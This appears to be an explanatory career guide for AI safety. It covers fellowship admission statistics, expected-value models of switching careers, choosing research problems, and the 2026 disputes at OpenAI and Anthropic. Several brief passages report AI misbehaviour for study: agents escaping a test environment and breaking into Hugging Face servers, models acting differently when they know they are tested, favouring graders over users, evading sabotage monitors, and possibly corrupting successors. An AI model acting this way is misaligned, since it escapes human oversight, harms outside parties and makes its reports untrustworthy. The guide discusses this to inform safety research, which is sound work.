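Reading about AI safety tests your interest more than your ability, so the next step is a small project to show employers. A would-be researcher could reproduce a published result on a small open model and write up where it fails. Someone interested in policy could write a four-page response to a draft AI rule. Forty to a hundred hours should be enough for either. MATS (2026) analysed applications to five cohorts of its research fellowship and found that a publication record was the most consistent sign of a good fellow. References from AI safety organisations counted most in selection, so it helps to do the project with someone in the field who could act as a reference.

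The next step is applying, which takes longer than people expect. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* records one applicant who spent 22 hours applying to MATS: four on the general form, 13 on questions from individual mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. The applicant didn't get an offer. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by someone who did, advises against applying to too many of the mentor-led groups that MATS calls streams. But eight of the nine streams this person applied to rejected them. If they had applied to only four of the nine, chosen at random, they would have had a 44% chance of including the one that accepted them.

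The last step is a review after 3 to 12 months. It works best if the person writes down beforehand what would make them continue, such as two interviews or a mentor's offer to work with them again.

Programme deadlines can add months to this schedule. MATS closed applications for its January 2027 cohort on 6 September, four and a half months before the start. It closed applications for summer 2026 on 18 January, so anyone hoping for summer 2027 may have only a few weeks left to apply.

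### What the main programmes report

MATS places fellows with experienced mentors for about three months and pays them a stipend. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage* reports that of 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, 804 reached the final stage, mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 got offers.

| Track | Applicants | Offers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
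| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants could choose several tracks, so a mathematician counted as a theory applicant may have received an offer for experimental work. The number of applicants has ranged from 878 to 2,210 across the last five cohorts.

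MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, earlier put the figure at 80% for pre-2025 alumni and said that 10% had founded safety organisations or teams. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports a harder start for an older cohort, with 61% of scholars working full time on AI safety within five months and 17% without a job.

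None of this shows how many fellows would have entered the field without MATS, which picks people who were already likely to enter it. A fairer test would compare fellows with the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list, who nearly got in. Of the 123 alumni who answered a MATS survey, 32 credited the program with improving their research skills and 30 with strengthening their CV, the two most common answers. But the survey was optional, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

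Anthropic's Fellows programme began with a pilot of 10 to 15 people and has taken more than 200 since early 2025. Fellows work for four months on a project that an Anthropic researcher proposes. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full time. Applicants don't need a doctorate or experience in machine learning, but USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) says they need strong Python. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of applicants, so outsiders can learn little about their own chances from the 35% figure.

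SPAR, which also matches newcomers with research mentors, is easier to get into. The applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS puts the acceptance rate for one recent SPAR cohort at about 18%, though it varied greatly between projects, and recommends applying to around five projects. SPAR at first rejected this applicant from all of them. Two mentors who had interviewed the applicant were surprised and got in touch, which revealed a misunderstanding about how selection worked. The applicant asked the organisers about it and got in, so it can be worth questioning a result that makes no sense.

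The Astra Fellowship lasts six months in Berkeley, California, and provides visas. Owain Evans, whose research team takes Astra fellows, expects to hire some of them permanently. A BlueDot course mainly helps with the reading. Finishing one shows interest but is weak evidence of research ability.

If admission to MATS and SPAR were statistically independent, an applicant with average odds at both would have a 23% chance of getting into at least one. The real chance is lower, because someone rejected by one programme is more likely to be rejected by the other.

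### How much a rejection tells you

The MATS analysis compared what people put in their applications with the ratings mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. These figures cover only people MATS accepted, so they don't show how well it screens out clearly unsuitable applicants. Even so, a near miss at MATS is weak evidence about whether someone would be a good researcher, and a bad score on a timed coding test is even weaker evidence.

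The stage at which an applicant is rejected is more informative than the rejection itself. In the summer 2026 MATS round, reaching the final stage put an applicant in the top 36%, and a place on a mentor's ranked list put them in the top 9%. MATS encourages people to reapply, and reapplicants tend to do better than first-time applicants, mainly in the early stages. This may be because they improved, or because weaker applicants didn't reapply.

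### Why a long shot can be worth taking

The best-developed criticism of advice to change career is *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*. Its example is Alice, a software engineer in her thirties who gives about 10% of her income to charity. She is considering six months off to look for an AI safety job. The essay treats this as a gamble in which each application has the same chance *p* of success. The attempt breaks even when

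*p* = *c*/(λ*V*),

where *c* is what a year of searching costs her, λ is the number of suitable jobs she can apply for each year, and *V* is how much more the new job is worth to her than the old one over the time she expects to hold it. *V* combines salary, donations and the good she expects to do.

Suppose searching costs $50,000 a year, 24 suitable jobs come up each year, and the new job would be worth $100,000 a year more to her for three years. She breaks even if each application has a 0.7% chance of success. At that rate, 12 applications in six months give her only an 8% chance of getting a job. A search that fails 92% of the time can therefore be reasonable if she really values the job that highly. How long her savings last doesn't change the break-even chance, only how much she stands to gain or lose.

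According to the essay itself, treating applications as independent is optimistic. If Alice's 12 applications are so similar that they amount to four independent ones, her chance of getting a job falls below 3%, and she loses on average about two-thirds of the $25,000 that six months cost her.

### What is best for the field

The field's interests differ from Alice's because an organisation with 100 posts still has 100 after she applies. Her application helps the field only if she is better than the person she displaces. The essay assumes that employers always pick the best candidates and examines how much one more applicant improves the quality of their hires.

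That depends on how unequal the applicants are. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 posts, and the average applicant would do work worth $100,000 in one of them. If ability follows an exponential distribution, in which good people are fairly common and extraordinary ones very rare, the average person hired does work worth about $400,000. A newcomer with a 5% chance of being hired might therefore value the attempt at $20,000. But the person they displace would have done work worth about $300,000 on average, so the attempt adds only 5% of the $100,000 difference, or $5,000. If the attempt also stops the newcomer giving $9,000 to charity, they believe they are doing good but leave the field worse off.

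In this example, extra applicants help the field until about 1,100 people apply, at which point 9% succeed. Beyond that, encouraging more people to apply does harm on average.

The answer changes if a few applicants are many times better than the rest. Success among many applicants then suggests that someone may be one of those few, and the gap between them and the person they displace grows with the number of applicants. In one such distribution, four times as many applicants doubles the gap. A field like that should search very widely and accept thousands of failures. According to the essay, nobody knows which kind of field AI safety is, yet career advisers encourage people anyway without tracking what happens to them.

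Later data from MATS give little support to the idea that a wider search finds better people. One cohort had 66% more applicants than the one before it, yet average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. Mentors may adjust their standards to the fellows they have, or the selection may be too noisy to find the best people in a larger pool. Lotka's figures on scientific papers suggest that a wider search could be valuable, because output is so uneven that a few people seem to matter enormously. Both findings can be true if nobody can identify those people from their applications.

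There is still no comparable data for jobs, as opposed to fellowships, and no systematic record of what people lose when their attempts fail. The time spent on applications can be roughly estimated. If everyone who reached the final stage of MATS in summer 2026 spent 22 hours and everyone else spent four, they spent about 23,000 hours in total, or nearly 12 working years, to choose 126 people for a programme that runs from June through August. Unpaid preparation could take far more time. If one in ten of the unsuccessful applicants had taken six months off, that would add another 100 years, so most of the waste the essay describes would come from people who quit before applying. A revised version of the essay recommends applying for a few jobs before quitting, and staying in your current job if a major funder rejects your request for a transition grant.

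### A worked example

If someone has a 10% chance of getting a post, would hold it for four years, and would be 20% better than the next applicant, the attempt is worth 0.1 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.08 of a year of the next applicant's work. That is about a month's work, which is less than the 200 hours a thorough attempt can take in reading alone.

| What would have happened otherwise | Calculation | Expected contribution |
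| --- | --- | --- |
| The next applicant takes the post | 0.1 × 4 × 0.2 | 0.08 years |
| 30% chance that the post stays empty | 0.1 × 4 × (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.2) | 0.20 years |
| The post stays empty | 0.1 × 4 × 1.2 | 0.48 years |
| The person founds a group and brings one newcomer into the field | 0.1 × 4 × (1.2 + 1) | 0.88 years |

The same attempt is six times as valuable if it is for a post that would otherwise stay unfilled, and 11 times as valuable if it is for founding a new group. The figure for founders generously assumes that the money would not have paid for equally good work elsewhere. It excludes staff who would have found other safety jobs, since the new group doesn't add their work to the field.

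The 20% is probably the least reliable number in the table. Employers can't detect a 20% difference between two candidates if applications predict performance as poorly as they do at MATS, so they will sometimes hire the worse one. But a displaced runner-up may take another safety post that would have stayed empty, and the successful applicant deserves some credit for that too.

The 0.08 figure assumes a window of four years. If the post starts a year from now, the expected window is 3.0 years on the middle forecast and 1.4 on the short one, which lowers the figure to 0.06 and 0.03 respectively.

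One of the more elaborate estimates, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, allows for replaceability and still finds a very high value for an extra early-career researcher, even on assumptions chosen to satisfy sceptics. Its author later could not trace the source of one figure, which Claude had helped to find, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. Basing a decision on the total would therefore be unwise.

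### How recruiters reply

MATS turns away 94% of applicants, even though it describes reducing the risk from unaligned AI as one of the world's most talent-constrained problems, because the field is short of mentors. It had about 100 mentors for 120 fellows this summer, so each experienced researcher who agrees to supervise creates about one more place.

Recruiters can also answer the displacement argument by pointing to fellows who create new jobs by starting organisations or teams. If 10% of a cohort of 120 do so, and each of the 12 organisations or teams employs five people, that makes 60 jobs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. This is a good answer, but it applies only to the minority of fellows who become founders, and some of them would have done so anyway.

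An older post, *Even more early-career EAs should try AI safety technical research*, argues that if careers differ enormously in how much good they do, a young person should list the things they might turn out to be brilliant at and try them in order of importance, even if most attempts fail. That makes sense for a 22-year-old who can try research over a summer, but much less sense for Alice. The criticism of career advice was mainly about people like her.

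In a forum reply to someone with similar doubts, one person who recruits for the field said that talented people often rule themselves out for lack of confidence, and mentioned two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Kairos, which runs SPAR, has therefore tried to word its decision emails so that they steer some people towards other options without discouraging those who would read too much into a rejection, which is hard to do in one email. Telling applicants roughly where they ranked would help both groups more.

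### Work outside research

Many organisations say their worst shortages are outside research. Todd told 80,000 Hours that many organisations in its surveys ask for people who can manage staff, keep accounts, hire and find offices. They also need people who can explain the risks to the public, and people in policy and government. He thinks someone without a background in AI can move into such roles within a couple of months.

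In an interview for the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Kidd considers being an "amplifier" an overlooked opportunity. Amplifiers know enough about research to help researchers, but contribute mostly by managing them and keeping projects on course. A former head of department who finds machine learning dull might do more good this way than by writing papers. Fit is also easier to test, because someone can offer to run a project or a workshop for a month and then ask the team whether it would have them back.

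The worked example applies to these jobs too. Many people in the wider economy are good finance managers, so a post is less likely to stay empty for lack of a capable candidate. But if a five-person research team would otherwise spend a fifth of its time on administration, one capable manager frees up the equivalent of a full-time researcher.

### Helping from an existing job

Todd suggests that people who stay where they are donate, spread accurate ideas about AI, and build political support for a pause in case one becomes necessary. Donating is the easiest of these to compare with changing career. If employing a safety researcher costs $200,000 a year, the $25,000 that Alice would lose in a failed attempt would pay for 0.125 years of research. That is more than the 0.08 years her attempt yields in the basic example, and she would need to be 31% better than the next applicant for the attempt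 to match the donation. But the donation is worth clearly less than a 10% chance of filling a post that would otherwise stay empty.

The choice between donating and working directly therefore depends on whether money or people are scarcer. Todd gives METR as an example of a good place to donate, but it has about 30 promising projects and enough staff for only one or two each quarter. Extra money helps there only if METR can find people to hire. If it can't, an applicant is worth far more than the donation, but only if the applicant is strong.

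### Reasons to decline, and when to stop

Some people should not go into AI safety even if they would probably get in. They may have children or parents to support, live where no safety organisation is hiring, or care more about something else. 80,000 Hours warns that thinking about extinction every day can be overwhelming and that prominent people in the field attract hostility.

Social pressure can make it hard to decline AI safety work. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would turn out fine. Whenever he said so, people asked whether he should keep working on it anyway because of the remaining 1% chance that it wouldn't. The post argues that people should notice when their top priority has become perhaps 100 times less important, and that others should let them step back. A commenter correctly answered that optimism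 about alignment is a minority view. That is a reason to doubt the researcher's 1% estimate, but it doesn't justify keeping people in work they no longer believe in.

A simple calculation can help applicants decide when to give up. Suppose an applicant is equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 15% chance of success per application, or a weak one, with a 2% chance. After one rejection, the probability that they are strong falls to 46%. After ten it is 19%, and the next application has less than a 5% chance of success. So one rejection is no reason to stop, but ten without an interview are a good reason to change the kind of role, ask for blunt feedback or go back to donating. Using up the savings set aside for the attempt is also a good reason, and so is dreading the work once the novelty has gone.

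Someone who already has a job in the field needs a different rule, because AI may overtake them while they are in it. It should depend on how much more the AI achieves with their help than without it. About every six months, a researcher could give the best available model one of their own projects and let it run without guidance. A colleague could then compare the result with a version the researcher had directed and checked, without knowing which is which. If the colleague finds the researcher's version no better twice in a row, the researcher should look for work where they still make a difference, such as checking results that matter more.

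The comparison should also include the researcher's salary. Suppose a group's AI agents do 100 units of useful work a year alone and 110 with the researcher's help. If spending the salary on computing power instead would raise the agents' output to 115, the group would do better to buy the computing power, even though the researcher would add 10 units.

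## Choosing a problem and an employer

People who find they can do safety work still have to choose a project and an employer. A poor choice can waste years, and some jobs that look like safety work make AI more dangerous.

### What to ask about a project

The most useful question to ask about a problem is whether anyone needs the result before AI does most research. A test for whether an automated researcher is hiding something is useless if it arrives a year after that researcher has trained its successor. Work on better ways to remove a known fault, such as flattery, can wait because AI agents already do it for a few dollars an hour.

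It also matters whether people can check the result. A researcher with no way to discover a mistake can go on making it for a decade. But if a computer can score the work, AI will soon do it more cheaply than people can. People will probably stay useful longest on projects whose results an expert can judge after a few days' thought but a program can't.

A project is worth more if it would help people steer or check automated research. For example, a good definition of honesty in a model would be just as useful if AI systems did the research instead of people.

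Finally, the person should be able to do the work unusually well. Even an urgent project that scores high on the other questions is a bad choice for someone who can't do it.

### Theory for AI of any ability

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for methods that would keep working however capable AI became. A commenter on *PSA* contrasts these with methods that only have to work on the earliest superintelligent systems. The second kind might be much easier to find, and might be enough if those systems have time to work out how to align their successors. But the commenter also says that ARC's methods only have to make a model follow its specification, so a model that secretly wanted to make paperclips but never acted on it would be acceptable.

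Irving, whose organisation Resolution combines theory with small experiments, illustrated the underlying problem to Reed with a story about Lyndon Johnson. As majority leader of the US Senate, Johnson could choose when to call a vote, so he waited in the chamber until enough senators had gone out for a snack to give him a majority. An equally skilled opponent could have pointed out the trick, and the Senate could have changed the rule. Irving hopes that a better-designed training process can make AI systems counterbalance each other in this way. Theorists would have to show when one AI can and can't reliably expose another's tricks.

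People need such answers before they trust AI to supervise AI, so the work is urgent. It is also hard to check, because a computer can verify a proof but someone has to judge whether its assumptions hold for a real model. One commenter on *PSA* thinks theory is in a slump because companies built capable AI by trial and error, without understanding intelligence. A defender of ARC replied that its methods would apply to today's language models and the work has a different balance of risk and reward. Both could be right. Theory suits people who can tell which assumptions matter, since AI may soon handle most of the proofs.

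### Experiments on current models

Experimenters study the faults that models already have. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists two findings from Apollo's work with OpenAI: models behave differently when they are aware of being tested, and they can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning continues. Other researchers deliberately build small models with a known fault, then test ways to detect or remove it.

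One urgent subject is the *chain of thought*, the text that models write while they reason. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Investigators relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned about how to carry out the attack. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. Research on how to keep their reasoning readable is useful only if it comes before companies commit to designs that hide it.

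Sceptics on *PSA* argue that people who try to align current systems will drift towards methods that work only because the models are weak. An experimenter can test for this by trying the same method on increasingly able models. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of attempted sabotage by a small model, 80% by a medium one and 50% by a large one. Although the monitor is failing, the result is valuable because companies learn not to rely on it. A steady 95% would be encouraging, though it couldn't rule out a sudden change above human level.

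### Mathematics for AI safety

In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to start from their own field. The survey covers logic, probability, algebra and analysis, and offers eight open problems that a working mathematician can attempt without experience in AI safety.

Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. It had learned to move right instead of to reach the coin, and no one could have told the difference from the training games because both rules led to the same moves.

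Levine reduces the game to a row of ten squares, with the agent on one and the coin on another. In most training games the coin lies at the right-hand end, but in a small fraction ε of them it lies on a random square. The problem is to find the probability that a small neural network, trained from random starting weights, will ignore the coin when it lies to the left.

The simplest case has a known answer. Suppose ε is zero, and the agent's only inputs are a constant 1 and the distance to the coin, which is negative if the coin is to the left. The agent multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and moves right if the total is positive. In training, the coin is always one to nine squares to the right, so many pairs of weights give the correct move every time.

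Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps and eventually settles on a ratio between them. Among pairs of weights with the same sum of squares, it favours the pair that makes the lowest total in training as high as possible. Here, that pair has equal weights. If the coin then lies three squares to the left, the total is proportional to 1 − 3 = −2, and the agent correctly goes left.

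If we measure the same distances in units of ten squares, they run from 0.1 to 0.9, and training then gives the distance only a tenth of the constant's weight.

| Unit of distance | Ratio of weights, constant to distance | Total with the coin three squares to the left | Move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One square | 1 to 1 | 1 + 1 × (−3) = −2 | Left, to the coin |
| Ten squares | 1 to 0.1 | 1 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.97 | Right, away from it |

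Changing the units of measurement reversed what the agent does, although both versions performed perfectly in training. The starting weights made no difference here, but they might in a network with a hidden layer. When Levine published the survey in September, nobody had worked out the probability that such a network ignores the coin, even for a hidden layer of two neurons. A newcomer could train a thousand of these networks on a laptop, count how many ignore the coin, guess a formula and try to prove it.

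A company has the same problem on a much larger scale if it trains a model on tasks where helping people and pleasing the person rating its answers always require the same behaviour. A formula for two hidden units wouldn't tell the company which rule its model had learned, but it might suggest what to measure, such as how the training data represent the thing that matters. Someone would then have to test that idea on larger networks.

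AI already does much of this kind of mathematics. While GPT-5.6 Sol was checking AI-written problems for Levine's wider collection, it found a gap in a published proof about when programs that can read each other's code will cooperate. It proposed a fix, and the proof's author, Andrew Critch, corrected the theorem.

Mathematicians may therefore contribute more by choosing definitions than by proving theorems. Levine gives the example of a system that recommends videos. Its designers want it to benefit users but never define "benefit", so they measure the time people spend watching. Content that makes people angry or addicted then scores well. No proof about maximising viewing time would fix this, because the mistake was using viewing time to measure benefit.

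A mathematician who wants to test their fit could spend a month on one of the eight problems. Levine also recommends the Iliad Intensive, a month-long course on the theory for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists.

### Policy, including slowing AI down

Policy work has the clearest deadline, because a government can't pause a training run with powers it doesn't yet have. 80,000 Hours thinks that slowing AI at the right moment would probably be good but may be difficult to do without bad side effects. For example, a country that slows down alone might lose its lead to a less careful one.

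Irving would slow AI development now. He thinks that existing models would keep the economy growing even if companies stopped training new ones, because people have only begun to learn how to use them. He admits that a pause would give up what stronger models could add. But he also thinks it would let companies use safer methods that make their systems two to ten times slower, which few would choose while competing to build stronger models.

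By September, a member of the UK House of Commons had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and there were plans for one in the US Congress. An international ban would need technical work, such as building a detector that can tell from outside a data centre whether it is training a forbidden model. An engineer can test such a detector on a real data centre, but it is much harder to check whether a law has made a catastrophe less likely.

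Governments can also do things that non-profits can't. While Irving worked at the UK AI Security Institute, it sometimes presented other groups' research to foreign governments along with its own. He says those governments took the research more seriously than they would have if the groups had presented it themselves, because governments sometimes listen only to other governments.

### How the options compare

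| Option | Do people need it before automation? | Can they check it? | Does it help steer or check automated research? | Who might do it unusually well? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory for any level of ability | Yes, if AI will supervise AI | Proofs, yes; assumptions, with difficulty | Yes, if it shows which methods must fail | People who have built a theory |
| Experiments on current models | Yes for hidden faults, no for well-known ones | Yes for today's models | Yes, directly | Careful experimenters with access to strong models |
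| Mathematics for AI safety | Definitions, yes; most proofs, no | Proofs, yes; relevance, with difficulty | Only if the result carries over to large models | Mathematicians whose field fits the problem |
| Policy and slowing AI | Yes | Slowly, and rarely with certainty | Indirectly, by gaining time and requiring checks | People whom officials trust, and hardware experts |

For most newcomers with technical skills, experiments that test how far people can trust AI's work seem like the best choice. This work is urgent, and results arrive quickly enough for people to learn whether they are good at it. Policy is better for someone who already has access to decision-makers. Theory is risky and makes sense for only a few people, but a mathematician can try it before giving anything up.

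### What AI companies offer

80,000 Hours suggests judging a job by how much the person shares the organisation's mission, how good the team is, how central the organisation is to the field, how much influence the role has and how well the person fits it. AI companies do well on several of these criteria because they have the strongest models and the most computing power, and they decide what to release.

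Access matters because some dangers appear long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model that only the company's staff are using might also try to corrupt its successor. An employee can watch for this during training.

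It is harder to show how much employees influence releases. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which shows that many share the concern, but a company doesn't have to act on a petition.

Irving thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for governments or non-profits. Companies already have a lot of safety researchers, so each additional one adds less. If the value of an extra researcher is inversely proportional to the number already present, someone who moves from a company team of 100 to a government team of ten becomes about ten times as useful. Irving expects researchers to object that nobody else would pursue their agenda, and he replies that the company would partly pick it up. He adds that it would probably be bad if all the safety researchers left companies at once.

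### Speeding up AI

The main argument against joining is that the person may do *capabilities* work, which makes AI systems more able and so leaves less time to make them safe. For *Anonymous advice*, an older collection, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take such jobs. The eleven who replied disagreed sharply.

One person wrote that nobody had a plan to stop AGI destroying the world, and that companies were bringing the danger closer in the hope of a profit. They would accept an AI job only at a company that wouldn't advance the most capable AI, publish its methods or excite others into joining the race. Another thought that a junior employee's new skills would probably do more good than their small contribution to capabilities would do harm, but warned against senior jobs in fundraising or publicity, which can speed up AI a great deal and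 teach little that is useful for safety.

A third supposed that a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI but ten with it, and that people have five years after AGI arrives before somebody causes a disaster. They can do half the work in those five years, so they need ten years beforehand to do the other half. For each year that capabilities work brings AGI forward, a twentieth of the problem is left unsolved. The example assumes that AGI only doubles the speed of the work. If it sped the work up twentyfold, people could finish within a year of its arrival, and they would lose much less by reaching AGI early.

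The two kinds of work are often hard to tell apart. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell. Even a pure gain in safety can do harm if it hides signs of a worse fault or encourages a company to release a model it would have held back. One of the experts therefore recommends ignoring the label and asking whether the work removes a likely bottleneck to AGI, for example by making large models much cheaper to train. By that standard, most student projects are harmless, and students should choose the ones that teach them most.

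### Pressure on judgement

Working at an AI company can also change what a person believes. One of the experts had noticed that employees tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and blamed this largely on wishful thinking and conformity. Another could imagine someone joining to learn, making friends, and coming to dismiss the risk without hearing any argument that would have convinced them at the start. This expert advised keeping friends who worry about AI and continuing to read new work about the danger.

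People also choose where to work, and Irving suspects that those who stay at the AI companies are the ones who expect good behaviour to carry over to stronger models. If so, employees' optimism is weaker evidence than it seems, even if none of them have changed their minds while working there. Their views still deserve some weight, because employees sometimes know reassuring things that outsiders don't.

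### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may also be unable to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI forecasts, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people there who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. A more serious dispute followed in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

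OpenAI said the fired safety team members had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons for the firings (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three replied in an open letter. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that they acted within the company's norms at the time:

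- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says the company told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was his job.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. When she later opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
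- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI's reasoning readable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

They also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model being harder to monitor. They say the story damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

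Outsiders can't settle this dispute while OpenAI keeps the details private. Both accounts could be partly true, because staff can break a written rule that nobody used to enforce. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and they ask it to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Whoever is right, the case shows that a safety researcher can lose their job suddenly over work with outsiders. Someone taking a similar job should ask for the rules in writing, get written approval before sharing anything sensitive, and keep enough savings to leave.

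Korbak had helped find out why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models was harder to monitor, which nobody could have done without access to those models. So the case is not evidence that safety work inside companies is useless.

### Working as an outside assessor

In a newer kind of job, researchers get some of this access without being employed by the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company gave six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compares them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other assessors have less access and more limited rights to publish.

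OpenAI followed in November, announcing four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months there, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control or the alignment of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication, but Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers can judge how much its findings prove.

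In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors the same access as employees. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to act, but agrees that it doesn't keep Altman's promise.

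These jobs fit the four questions very well, since assessors check the systems that will do automated research. But the jobs depend on the companies' consent, and there are few of them, although the assessors' employers also do other work and have money to expand. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If half of that goes on other things and a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the rest would pay for almost 180 years of one researcher's work.

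### Is Anthropic an exception?

Some people would refuse to work at most AI companies but make an exception for the one they consider most responsible, which for many has been Anthropic. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

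The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they agree about Anthropic but not about what it should do. A company can also be unsafe yet safer than its rivals. The statement does undermine the common assumption that any job at Anthropic is good for safety. An employee who improves the training of its next model may speed up the whole race, because competitors try to catch up. An Anthropic employee who helps METR's staff get the evidence they need is in a very different position.

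### Persuading people not to speed up AI

The mathematician who described colleagues' incredulous stares would rather talk people out of joining AI companies than recruit them to work on alignment, because dissuading them is much easier.

Suppose 100 conversations could persuade either 20 people to turn down capabilities jobs or two people to take safety jobs that would otherwise stay empty. If AI companies replace each of the 20 with somebody 90% as good, they lose the equivalent of two people's work. The two approaches are then equally valuable, assuming a person in a capabilities job does as much harm as a person in a safety job does good. If the replacements are only half as good, the companies lose the equivalent of ten people's work, and persuading people to turn down capabilities jobs is five times as valuable.

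The claim is therefore most convincing for exceptional people whom a company can't easily replace, and weak for a competent graduate competing with hundreds of others for the same job. One of 80,000 Hours' experts also thinks the money behind capabilities work far outweighs anything a few concerned individuals could add or withhold.

Researchers could have more effect as a group than individually. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Xiaoyu He, who argues that mathematicians have unusual leverage because AI companies recruit many of their staff from universities. If one professor refuses a job, the company hires the next person on its list, but if most of the list refuses, the company has to hire weaker candidates.

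A company would also have fewer concerned staff if only the people who worry about extinction stayed away. This is a good reason not to discourage someone who wants to join a safety team and argue for caution, but it doesn't apply to mathematicians who have never thought about extinction, since they wouldn't have argued for caution anyway. For them, the mathematician's priority seems right, and the conversation takes little effort. It may go better if it includes a suggestion of other work, because people often accept an alternative more readily than a prohibition.

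### When a safety job becomes capabilities work

A job can change without a new title. These signs should worry a safety researcher:

- The team measures its success by how useful the model is or how cheaply it trains, and nobody could say what danger the last project reduced.
- Safety findings never delay a release or change how the company trains a model.
- The company quickly uses results that improve its products, but leaves results about faults in a drawer and won't let outside assessors see them.
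- The researcher keeps getting promoted and keeps putting off the safety project they joined to do.
- They have become much less worried about AI but can't name the evidence that changed their mind.

One sign alone may have an innocent explanation. A company might release a model on schedule despite a finding because the fault was minor, and some secrecy is sensible when a result would help competitors build stronger models. Several signs lasting six months are harder to explain innocently. The researcher could first ask for a different project, since one expert thinks people can often shift a job at an AI company towards safety. If the manager refuses, Irving's advice to move to a government or a non-profit becomes much more persuasive, because the researcher would no longer be giving up safety work by leaving.
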